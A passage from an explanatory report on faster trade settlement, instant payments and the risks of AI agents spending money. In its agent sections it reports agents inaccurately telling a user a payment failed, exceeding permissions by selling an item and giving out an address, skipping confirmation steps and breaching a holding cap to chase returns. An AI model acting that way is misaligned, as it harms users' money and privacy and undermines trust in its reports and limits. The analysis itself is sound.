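The May figures come from DTCC (2024), the July figures from SIFMA, ICI and DTCC, and the latest from DTCC's *Equities by the Numbers*, which gives a lower starting point of 2.83% for the depository. By April 2026, the depository's failure rate was slightly above that figure but below the other starting point of 3.24%, and the change is small either way. Ontario's securities regulator also found no significant change in settlement failures in Canada, according to Finadium's *OSC publishes findings on post-T+1 settlement fails*.

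Firms far from New York had more trouble. *What we're learning along the way*, a review by Swift, the network that carries many banks' settlement messages, reports an overall late-settlement rate of 2.49% before the change and 2.58% a year later. For North American trades, the rate rose by 9% among firms in the Asia-Pacific region and 5% among those in Europe, but fell by 7% among those in North America. These changes are relative to each region's earlier rate, so a 9% rise would take a rate of 2.5% to about 2.7%. In summer, the five hours after the New York close run from 5 a.m. to 10 a.m. in Tokyo.

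Foreign investors may also have less time to buy the dollars they need. One European bank blamed T+1 for a 50% increase in failed currency settlements, according to WatersTechnology's *Row breaks out over cause of FX settlement fails*, but industry groups disputed this.

Failure rates can also stay stable while firms do more work. A year after the change, 31% of respondents to a survey for Citi's *Securities Services Evolution 2025* (2025) said that pressures from failed trades strongly affected their organisation. Another survey, cited by Swift, found that firms still resolved 51% of problem cases by e-mail or telephone.

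### Fewer late corrections

DTCC's annual report on its matching services, *Central Matching Service Provider (“CMSP”)*, gives monthly counts of the confirmations that brokers sent late or cancelled. A broker may cancel a confirmation because it contains an error.

| | April 2024, under T+2 | December 2024, under T+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmations sent | 35.7 million | 36.6 million |
| Sent after the day of the trade | 450,339 (1.3%) | 53,833 (0.15%) |
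| Cancelled | 224,394 (0.63%) | 167,802 (0.46%) |

Late submissions fell by 88% and cancellations by 25%. Swift also saw a sharp fall in cancellation messages. Firms had spent years automating their systems for T+1, so they probably made fewer errors recording trades, or caught more of them before sending anything out.

This comparison is rough because April is the only full month of T+2 in the report, and DTCC counts all cancellations, including those unrelated to errors.

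A mistaken trade that both sides record correctly does not appear as an error in either set of figures. If a broker buys 10,000 shares instead of 100 and pays for them on time, the trade settles normally. The figures therefore support only the conclusion that most firms can correct trade details in much less time than they used to have.

### Payments that arrive in seconds

European Union law requires banks to complete an instant transfer in euros within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. Banks in the euro area have had to accept such transfers since January 2025 and to offer them to customers since October 2025. Britain's Faster Payments, which started in 2008, usually takes seconds but can take up to two hours. The United States has two instant payment systems, RTP, which is owned by large banks, and FedNow, which the Federal Reserve launched in 2023.

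| System | Maximum for one payment |
|---|---|
| Euro instant transfers | None in law, though customers can set their own |
| Faster Payments | £1 million |
| RTP | $10 million |
| FedNow | $10 million |

US limits on instant payments have risen quickly, though banks can set lower limits for their customers. RTP raised its limit from $1 million in February 2025, according to Digital Transactions' *FedNow Announces a $10 Million Transaction Limit, Set for November*. FedNow's limit started at $500,000, rose to $1 million in 2025 and reached $10 million that November. Crowdfund Insider's *FedNow’s Rate Limit Increase to $10 Million “Pivotal”* (2026) reports 2.73 million FedNow payments worth $271 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an average of about $99,000.

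These limits cap the size of each mistaken payment but not how many can be sent. Deutsche Bank's $6 billion error in 2015 would have taken 600 FedNow payments. A clerk would not send that many by accident, but a faulty program easily could.

Instant payments are irrevocable once they have gone through, so the payer's bank can only request a return. It sends a standard electronic message that identifies the payment and gives a reason, and the recipient's bank replies with a message accepting or refusing the request. If it accepts, it sends the money back as a separate payment. FedNow's $10 million limit also applies to returns, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Customer credit transfer and liquidity management transfer network limit increases* (2025), so a bank can return even the largest FedNow payment in one transfer.

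A bank can have just as long to ask for an instant payment back as for a slower one. In the euro area, the limit for recalling a duplicate is 10 business days for both instant and ordinary transfers. But an instant payment leaves no earlier period in which the payer's bank could stop the money without asking anyone, and the recipient can spend it sooner.

### A duplicated $10 million transfer

Suppose a company owes a supplier $10 million. Its software sends the payment twice at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday, and an employee notices at 2:20 p.m.

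| Method | Where the duplicate is at 2:20 p.m. | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Batch sent at the end of the day | Still at the company's bank | Have the bank delete it |
| Same-day wire | Probably at the supplier's bank, and final | Ask for it back |
| Instant payment | In the supplier's account since about 2 p.m., and final | Ask for it back |

If the payment goes in the batch, the company loses nothing. Even if it noticed the mistake the next morning, its bank could send a reversal within five banking days of settlement under the rules for US batch payments, although a reversal can fail if the money has left the recipient's account.

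The wire and the instant payment leave the company in nearly the same position. It has a strong claim to the second $10 million, and a solvent supplier that wants to keep a customer will probably return the money within a day or two. At an interest rate of 4%, each day of delay costs the company about $1,100 in interest.

A bank may hold a large wire for review, so the company has some chance of catching it at 2:20. If the software makes the same mistake late on a Saturday night, the wire waits until the system next opens, but the instant payment arrives immediately, and the company's staff may not see it until Monday.

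If the supplier is about to go bankrupt, those differences could cost the company most of the $10 million.

### Does speed make errors permanent?

When payments become final after ten seconds instead of a day, payers lose the chance to stop a mistaken one without anyone else's help. They keep the same legal claim to get the money back, so the harm from faster payment depends on how often they used to stop payments themselves.

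Firms seem to have made little use of the time before settlement to correct mistaken share trades. Knight, Citigroup and Mizuho all discovered their large trading errors within minutes, but the trades were already binding, so an extra day before settlement would not have released the firms from them.

Citibank discovered its mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders within a day, as did Deutsche Bank with its payment to a hedge fund and KfW with its payment to Lehman Brothers. A one-day delay before the money left the sender's bank might have let all three cancel their payments.

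Faster settlement also reveals some errors earlier, because both sides have to compare their records sooner. According to DTCC, the share of US trades that firms had checked and affirmed by 9 p.m. on the day of the trade rose from 83% in April 2024 to 96% by December, and averaged nearly 96% in 2025.

The main reason for faster settlement is to reduce the risk from a buyer failing before it pays, not to deal with mistakes. If that happens, the seller could lose money, and so could the clearing house that guarantees the trade. A broker that buys $100 million of shares a day owes for $200 million of unsettled purchases under T+2 but only $100 million under T+1. After the US moved to T+1, the average deposits that firms must keep at the clearing house to cover such risks fell from $12.8 billion to $9.8 billion, according to SIFMA, ICI and DTCC.

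Every firm gets this benefit every day, while a longer settlement period helps only the few firms that make a mistake and find it in the extra time. The case for T+1 is therefore strong for shares. The case for speed is weaker for large payments between businesses, where a delay of a few hours would often have stopped an expensive error.

### Overnight trading and tokenised shares

New overnight sessions keep some US exchanges open for 23 hours a day, five days a week. The deadline for requesting a cancellation is harder to meet overnight, although it is no shorter. If a program sells the wrong shares at 1 a.m. and its owner finds out at 7 a.m., the request would be five and a half hours too late. But the owner still has 14 hours to correct the trade's details before 9 p.m., compared with five hours after a trade made at 4 p.m. DTCC planned to lengthen the clearing house's hours from the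 second quarter of 2026, according to Mondo Visione's *DTCC Executives 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Outlook* (2026).

Some markets settle certain trades on the same day (T+0). Securities depositories in the European Union already settle a "non-negligible" number of trades this way, according to the EU's regulation, which allows them to continue. SIFMA, ICI and DTCC oppose requiring T+0 for the whole US market. They argue that it would mean reinventing many processes and widen the gap with countries that settle more slowly.

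Tokenised settlement could remove the delay between trade and settlement. A tokenised share is a record of ownership on a blockchain or similar shared ledger. If the money is on the same ledger, a program can exchange the two in a single step that either happens in full or not at all. Neither side has to trust the other to deliver later, but there is also no time to borrow missing shares or to net a mistaken sale against a purchase.

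This could prevent some of the largest errors, because a seller must have the shares before it can trade. Mizuho's customer had one J-Com share to sell, so such a system would have rejected an order for 610,000. Knight could not have sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The protection would disappear if the system automatically lent sellers any shares they lacked, as many traders would probably want.

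Faster settlement would make other errors more expensive. The Samsung Securities employees who sold shares that did not exist could not withdraw the proceeds before the trades settled. With immediate settlement, they could have moved the money to a bank before the firm blocked their accounts.

Whether anyone can reverse a tokenised trade depends on who controls the ledger. In December 2025 the SEC's staff allowed DTC, the US share depository, to run a three-year trial of tokenised shares, planned to start in the second half of 2026. The trial's design lets DTC reverse mistaken transfers, much as Tether can destroy and reissue misdirected USDT.

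### Slowing payments down on purpose

British banks must normally get a payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, they have been able to hold a payment for up to three more business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the customer. The bank can use the time only to contact the customer or someone else who can help, such as the police. It must tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges.

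This power is for fraud, so a bank cannot use it merely because a payment looks like a typing error. Most mistakes, such as a duplicate payment to a regular supplier, give the bank no reason to suspect a crime.

Holding payments hurts customers whose payments are genuine. If a bank holds 1,000 payments and 100 of them are frauds, it may prevent 100 losses, but it also delays 900 genuine payments, perhaps including one for a house purchase due to complete that afternoon. The bank's duty to pay interest and charges does not cover every consequence of a missed deadline.

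Longer delays also cost more. If a company makes 1,000 payments a year of $10 million each and its bank holds each one for a day, the recipients together lose about $1.1 million in interest at 4%. A one-hour hold costs them about $46,000. The payer may earn the interest that the recipients lose, but a recipient that is short of cash may have to borrow to pay its own bills.

A bank can reduce these costs by delaying only unusual payments. FedNow lets banks limit the value and pace of payments for different groups of customers, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit*. A bank could let a company pay its regular suppliers instantly but hold a second payment of the same amount to the same supplier until an employee approves it. That would catch the duplicate in the example above.

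Such a rule works only for errors that someone anticipated. It would not have stopped Citibank's payments to the Revlon lenders, which matched the bank's own records. A one-hour hold would have ended long before anyone noticed the mistake.

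## What changes when an AI agent makes the trade or payment?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal its user describes in ordinary words. It chooses its own steps, which may include spending money. Older trading programs follow rules that a programmer wrote, but an agent's user may not know in advance what it will buy, from whom or when.

The publicly known agent errors are tiny compared with those of Knight or Citigroup. But agents let ordinary customers make automated errors without the controls a trading firm is supposed to have. Customers may also have to bear the loss, because the rules on disputed payments mainly protect people whose money someone else spent without permission. The most reliable safeguard is a spending cap that the agent cannot change.

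### Lobstar Wilde gives away its tokens

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger about 52.4 million crypto tokens, worth about $442,000 on paper, instead of about $300 worth. Its developer, Nik Pash, explained the error in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he published as pashpashpash. Pash had given the agent a wallet with $50,000, a Twitter account and access to trading programs, and told it to have fun.

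Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent fell into a routine of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money on Twitter. The error happened in four steps:

1. The agent's session crashed because the name of one of its tools exceeded a 200-character limit.
2. Pash started a new session, which kept the agent's saved files but not its conversation. The software normally prompts an agent to save important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but the crash bypassed that step. No file mentioned the 52 million tokens.
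3. The agent read its old messages. They showed its routine of giving tokens away, but it did not work out from them what was already in the wallet.
4. A stranger asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of tokens, checked the balance afterwards, treated the whole balance as the new purchase and sent it all.

Others explained the error differently. An observer quoted by HodlFM suspected a misplaced decimal, and Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reported that the agent had sent 1,000 times the intended number. The OECD incident database entry, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), attributes the transfer to a misread request. Pash's account deserves more weight because Pash could inspect the agent's files and messages. It also explains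 why a decimal error looked plausible. Depending on the token's price, $300 would have bought about 36,000 to 63,000 tokens, so the agent sent roughly 800 to 1,500 times too many.

The recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026). HodlFM reported that the sale cut the total value of all LOBSTAR tokens to around $600,000, before it rebounded to more than $8 million. The agent therefore could not have sold its holding for $442,000 either.

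The net loss is hard to measure because the agent had received nearly all the tokens for free. The publicity also led people to trade the token, which earned fees for the wallet. Pash says the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day, six times what it had started with, though few owners of an agent can expect to recover the money lost to a mistake this way.

### A second hotel room and an unexpected visitor

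In September 2026 a journalist tried to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in California with Muse, Meta's personal agent. Muse reported that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, but the card had been charged, according to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a French summary of an article in The Information. Muse had also made two bookings for the same stay. Hotel staff cancelled one, which saved the journalist $408 plus taxes and fees.

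This was an ordinary duplication error, and it ended well because the journalist was watching and the hotel was willing to help. An agent that mistakes a successful payment for a failed one is especially likely to pay twice, because retrying is the sensible response to a failed payment.

Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that another Muse user asked it to handle an item for sale on Facebook Marketplace. Without the seller realising, Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out the seller's home address and arranged a pickup. Meta was investigating whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on permission the seller had already given. If it had permission, the sale was arguably not an error.

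### How often agents pay wrongly in tests

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 AI models 80 payment tasks each. The agents had small budgets to buy financial data and paid in the stablecoin USDC. The sellers were simulated, and some were dishonest. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed, and 119 of those (12% of all runs) included a payment or budget error. The most common failures were paying twice for the same data and paying more than the seller's list price.

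Results varied widely between models. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 made no payment or budget errors, while GPT-6 Luna passed only two of the 26 tasks that centred on dishonest sellers. Each model attempted each task only once, so a model with a perfect record might still make errors. A model that made an error in 3% of payments would have about a 9% chance of completing 80 tasks without one.

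The error rate is also a poor measure of the money lost. In one task, a seller asked for a second payment of $0.001 for a data sheet that the agent had already bought. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid and failed the task, spending $0.013 in all. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the sheet from another seller for $0.010 and passed, but spent more, $0.022 in all. The researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the service the agents used to access these models, so it would be useful for others to repeat the test.

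Agents can also get the right result without following the correct procedure. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tested 18 models on 90,000 payment tasks and found that ten of them sometimes skipped a confirmation step at checkout, the worst about 5% of the time. Someone who checked only whether the payments had gone through would not have noticed the skipped steps.

An instruction to respect a limit is a weak safeguard too. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight older models in simulated economic jobs, including managing a portfolio with a cap on the size of a holding. All eight refused when a user asked them to exceed the cap. But when they were given a target for returns and no request to exceed the cap, two exceeded it in more than 90% of cases. The payment or trading system should therefore enforce the limit, so that the agent cannot ignore it.

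### What agents may do with an account

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month and to users in Europe. Depending on which accounts the user connects, Dots can browse the web, send e-mails and make purchases without being asked, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. The trading platforms Robinhood and Coinbase let agents manage customers' investments, according to American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*.

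Purchases by AI agents were still rare in April, when an American Express executive told Fortune (2026) that there had probably been as many press releases about them as transactions. The small number of known errors may only reflect how few payments agents had made.

Many banks let agents' payments through and look for problems later. American Banker's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* cites a survey by Darwinium, which sells fraud controls, in which 48% of respondents allowed AI transactions by default and monitored them afterwards. Another 31% blocked them unless someone had explicitly allowed them.

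### Signed mandates

Payment companies are building systems to show what a customer allowed an agent to do. Google released the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to its documentation, existing payment systems assume a person is clicking "buy" and cannot show whether an agent's request reflects what the user wanted.

AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed records that nobody can alter without detection. The original version had separate mandates for the customer's request, the final basket and the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The 2026 version has two, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog. The checkout mandate records what the customer wants to buy and on what conditions, and the payment mandate covers the amount, payment method and timing. Both stay open while the agent is shopping and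 close when the basket is final.

Suppose a customer signs a mandate for one printer costing up to $300. If the agent tries to pay $2,800, the card company has grounds to refuse the payment because it conflicts with the mandate. If the agent buys a $280 printer that does not work with the customer's computer, the mandate helps only if it mentioned the computer.

A mandate provides evidence of what the customer intended, and exchanges and blockchains lack that evidence. The customer states the intention before the payment, when they have no loss to recover by claiming that a bad purchase was a mistake.

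PayPal says accountability under AP2 rests with real-world parties such as the user, the merchant or the card issuer. The mandate does not make the agent or its developer responsible. The rules are still changing. Google and Mastercard have handed their systems to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group. Its technology chief, Kaushik, warned that payments by agents risk "unclear accountability" without strong safeguards. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for payment cards, was still collecting comments on a draft framework in September 2026, according to Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026).

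### Who pays for the agent's mistake?

US law limits what consumers lose when someone makes a payment from their account without permission. Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from a trade group for retail banks, sets out the limits:

| Type of payment | Most the customer can lose if the payment was unauthorised | When the limit may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or bank transfer | $50 if reported within two days of discovery, $500 if reported within 60 days, no limit after that | The customer gave someone access, and that person went beyond what the customer allowed |
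| Credit card | $50 | The person who paid had actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card |

The big card networks go further and don't hold customers liable for unauthorised payments at all. But connecting a card to an agent may legally count as giving it access or authority, a question the association considers unsettled. The bank has to prove that a payment was authorised, and a signed mandate might make that easier.

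Suppose an AI agent with permission to buy one $280 printer buys ten. If the law treats the nine extra purchases as unauthorised, a customer who paid by credit card loses at most $50. If it treats the agent as having authority, the customer owes $2,520 for the extra printers, unless the shop takes them back.

If an AI agent orders ten printers by mistake, restitution is unlikely to help the buyer, because the shop has delivered goods in return for the money. Most US states also recognise contracts that programs make with each other, even if no person reviewed the terms. Citibank could argue that Revlon's lenders had no right to its money yet, but the shop has a contract for the printers it sold.

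Several banks, including Bank of America and ING, have warned that customers may have to pay when an authorised agent misunderstands them (KSL, *Your AI can shop for you*). Companies that let agents trade shares take the same position (Finder, *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*). *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a group of researchers who think the main weakness of the new market is that nobody has to repay a customer whose agent makes a disastrous trade.

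In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express promises to protect US credit card customers when a registered AI agent departs from an instruction the customer has confirmed. The agent must have sent the instruction to American Express, and the customer must first try to return the goods. The company may reject claims based on subjective instructions, such as a request for something "really nice". The terms suit specific instructions, such as to buy a product if it costs less than $300, an example the company's innovation chief gave in American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*.

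The protection will not cover payments made outside the card system. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may choose new payment systems, including ones based on stablecoins, that offer customers fewer rights. If a user asks an agent only to pay as cheaply as possible, the agent could save a 2% fee but give up the user's right to dispute the payment.

### A formula for the loss

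When a program keeps making the same mistake, the size of the loss depends mostly on how long it runs:

*unrecovered loss* = *loss rate* × (*time to detect* + *time to stop*) − *amount recovered*

Knight lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes, which comes to $450 million before any recovery, close to the SEC's figure of over $460 million. If Knight had disconnected the system after five minutes, it would have lost about $50 million at the same rate. The real loss did not grow so evenly, because it also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions.

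Suppose that a small company's purchasing agent wrongly concludes that a $200 order has failed and repeats it every ten seconds, which costs $1,200 a minute. An employee notices after three hours and takes another ten minutes to stop it. The suppliers eventually refund 60% of the money. The table compares this agent with one ten times as fast, and shows what happens if the bank limits the agent's payments to a total of $5,000 a day.

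| | Spent by mistake | Refunded | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, no cap | $228,000 | $136,800 | $91,200 |
| Ten times as fast, no cap | $2,280,000 | $1,368,000 | $912,000 |
| Original agent, $5,000 cap | $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Ten times as fast, $5,000 cap | $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |

Without a cap, the loss grows in proportion to the agent's speed and to the time before someone stops it. The cap limits the loss in a single day to $5,000, regardless of speed or how long the agent runs. The original agent reaches that limit in about four minutes and the faster one in 25 seconds, and both then stop spending.

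A daily cap limits what one agent can spend in a day, but losses can still add up across days and agents. If the fault starts on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, the agent can spend up to $5,000 on each of four days. A company with 100 agents could lose $500,000 in a day unless it also caps their total. A low cap also blocks genuine large purchases, so someone has to be able to approve exceptions. People who approve many exceptions may stop reading the requests, as Citigroup's trader did with the 711 warnings.

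Lobstar Wilde's error was a single transfer, so the formula doesn't fit it. Faster detection would not have helped after the tokens were sent. A cap of $500 per transfer would have stopped the transfer, as long as the wallet enforced the cap and valued the tokens correctly.

### Will agents make more errors permanent?

The argument that mistakes by AI agents will be harder to undo has four premises. Agents act faster than people notice. The deadlines for undoing a mistake assume that a person is paying attention. The recipient may also be a program, which passes the money on at once. And many copies of one model may make the same mistake together. The argument is strong for crypto wallets and instant transfers without a cap, but much weaker for card purchases.

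Even if agents' errors were as easy to undo as people's, more payments would mean more losses. The consultancy McKinsey projects that agents will handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of commerce by 2030, according to American Banker. If 0.1% of that were paid by mistake and half of the mistaken payments were recovered, the losses would be $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion a year. The premises matter for whether agents would also reduce the share that is recovered.

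Trading software has acted faster than people can for years, as it did at HanMag. Shopping agents are often slower than trading software. The new danger is that they allow fast, unattended spending by people who have no staff to monitor it. An agent still has to go through a broker to trade on the stock market, and US brokers must apply their order limits whether a person or software places the order. On a public blockchain, an agent can transact without any intermediary.

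**Deadlines.** The owner of an agent that trades overnight can easily miss a US exchange's 30-minute deadline for disputing a trade. Customers have days or weeks to dispute card and bank payments, so an agent's speed hardly matters there, but the rules may not cover the mistake. Blockchains have no deadline because they have no process for disputing a payment.

Visa's *AI agents and security* says that monitoring can flag anomalies within milliseconds and that disputes can start automatically. Visa sells such services, but the claim is plausible for obvious errors. A simple program could have flagged a $442,000 transfer from a wallet that usually sent a few hundred dollars. It would have more trouble flagging the purchase of a $280 printer that the customer did not want. Automatic limits also work only if someone connects them, which Knight had failed to do.

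The premise with the least evidence is that automated recipients make mistaken payments harder to recover. Money can disappear quickly even when the recipient is a person, as when the person who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them almost immediately. Automation can weaken a legal claim, as it did in the HanMag case. But a seller could also program its software to return duplicate payments at once, faster than the 20 working days that a British bank may take to answer a customer.

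Copies of one AI model can make the same mistake for many customers. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the second charge all nine times a seller charged it twice, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. If 10,000 customers used a model with the same weakness and each paid a dishonest seller $50 twice, they would lose $500,000 in total, but few would sue over $50. Copies that sold many companies' shares at once could push down all their prices. Outside regular hours, US exchanges would then cancel fewer of the trades than if only one company's shares had fallen.

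A second copy of the model is also a poor check on the first, because it may miss the same error, as Citibank's three reviewers did. A different model, or a simple program that compares each charge with past receipts, is more likely to catch it. But when many copies make the same error, thousands of identical complaints are easier to notice than one, and the company that runs the model may be able to stop every copy.

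An agent can lose only the money it can reach, unless it can borrow or, like HanMag, trade options that can lose more than the account holds. This limit protects someone who gives an agent a separate account with $500 in it far more than someone who connects a savings account. The researchers in Lichtenberg's article imagine a customer who asks an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars and finds that it has made a bet with borrowed money instead. A customer can avoid that risk by giving the agent an account that does not allow borrowing.
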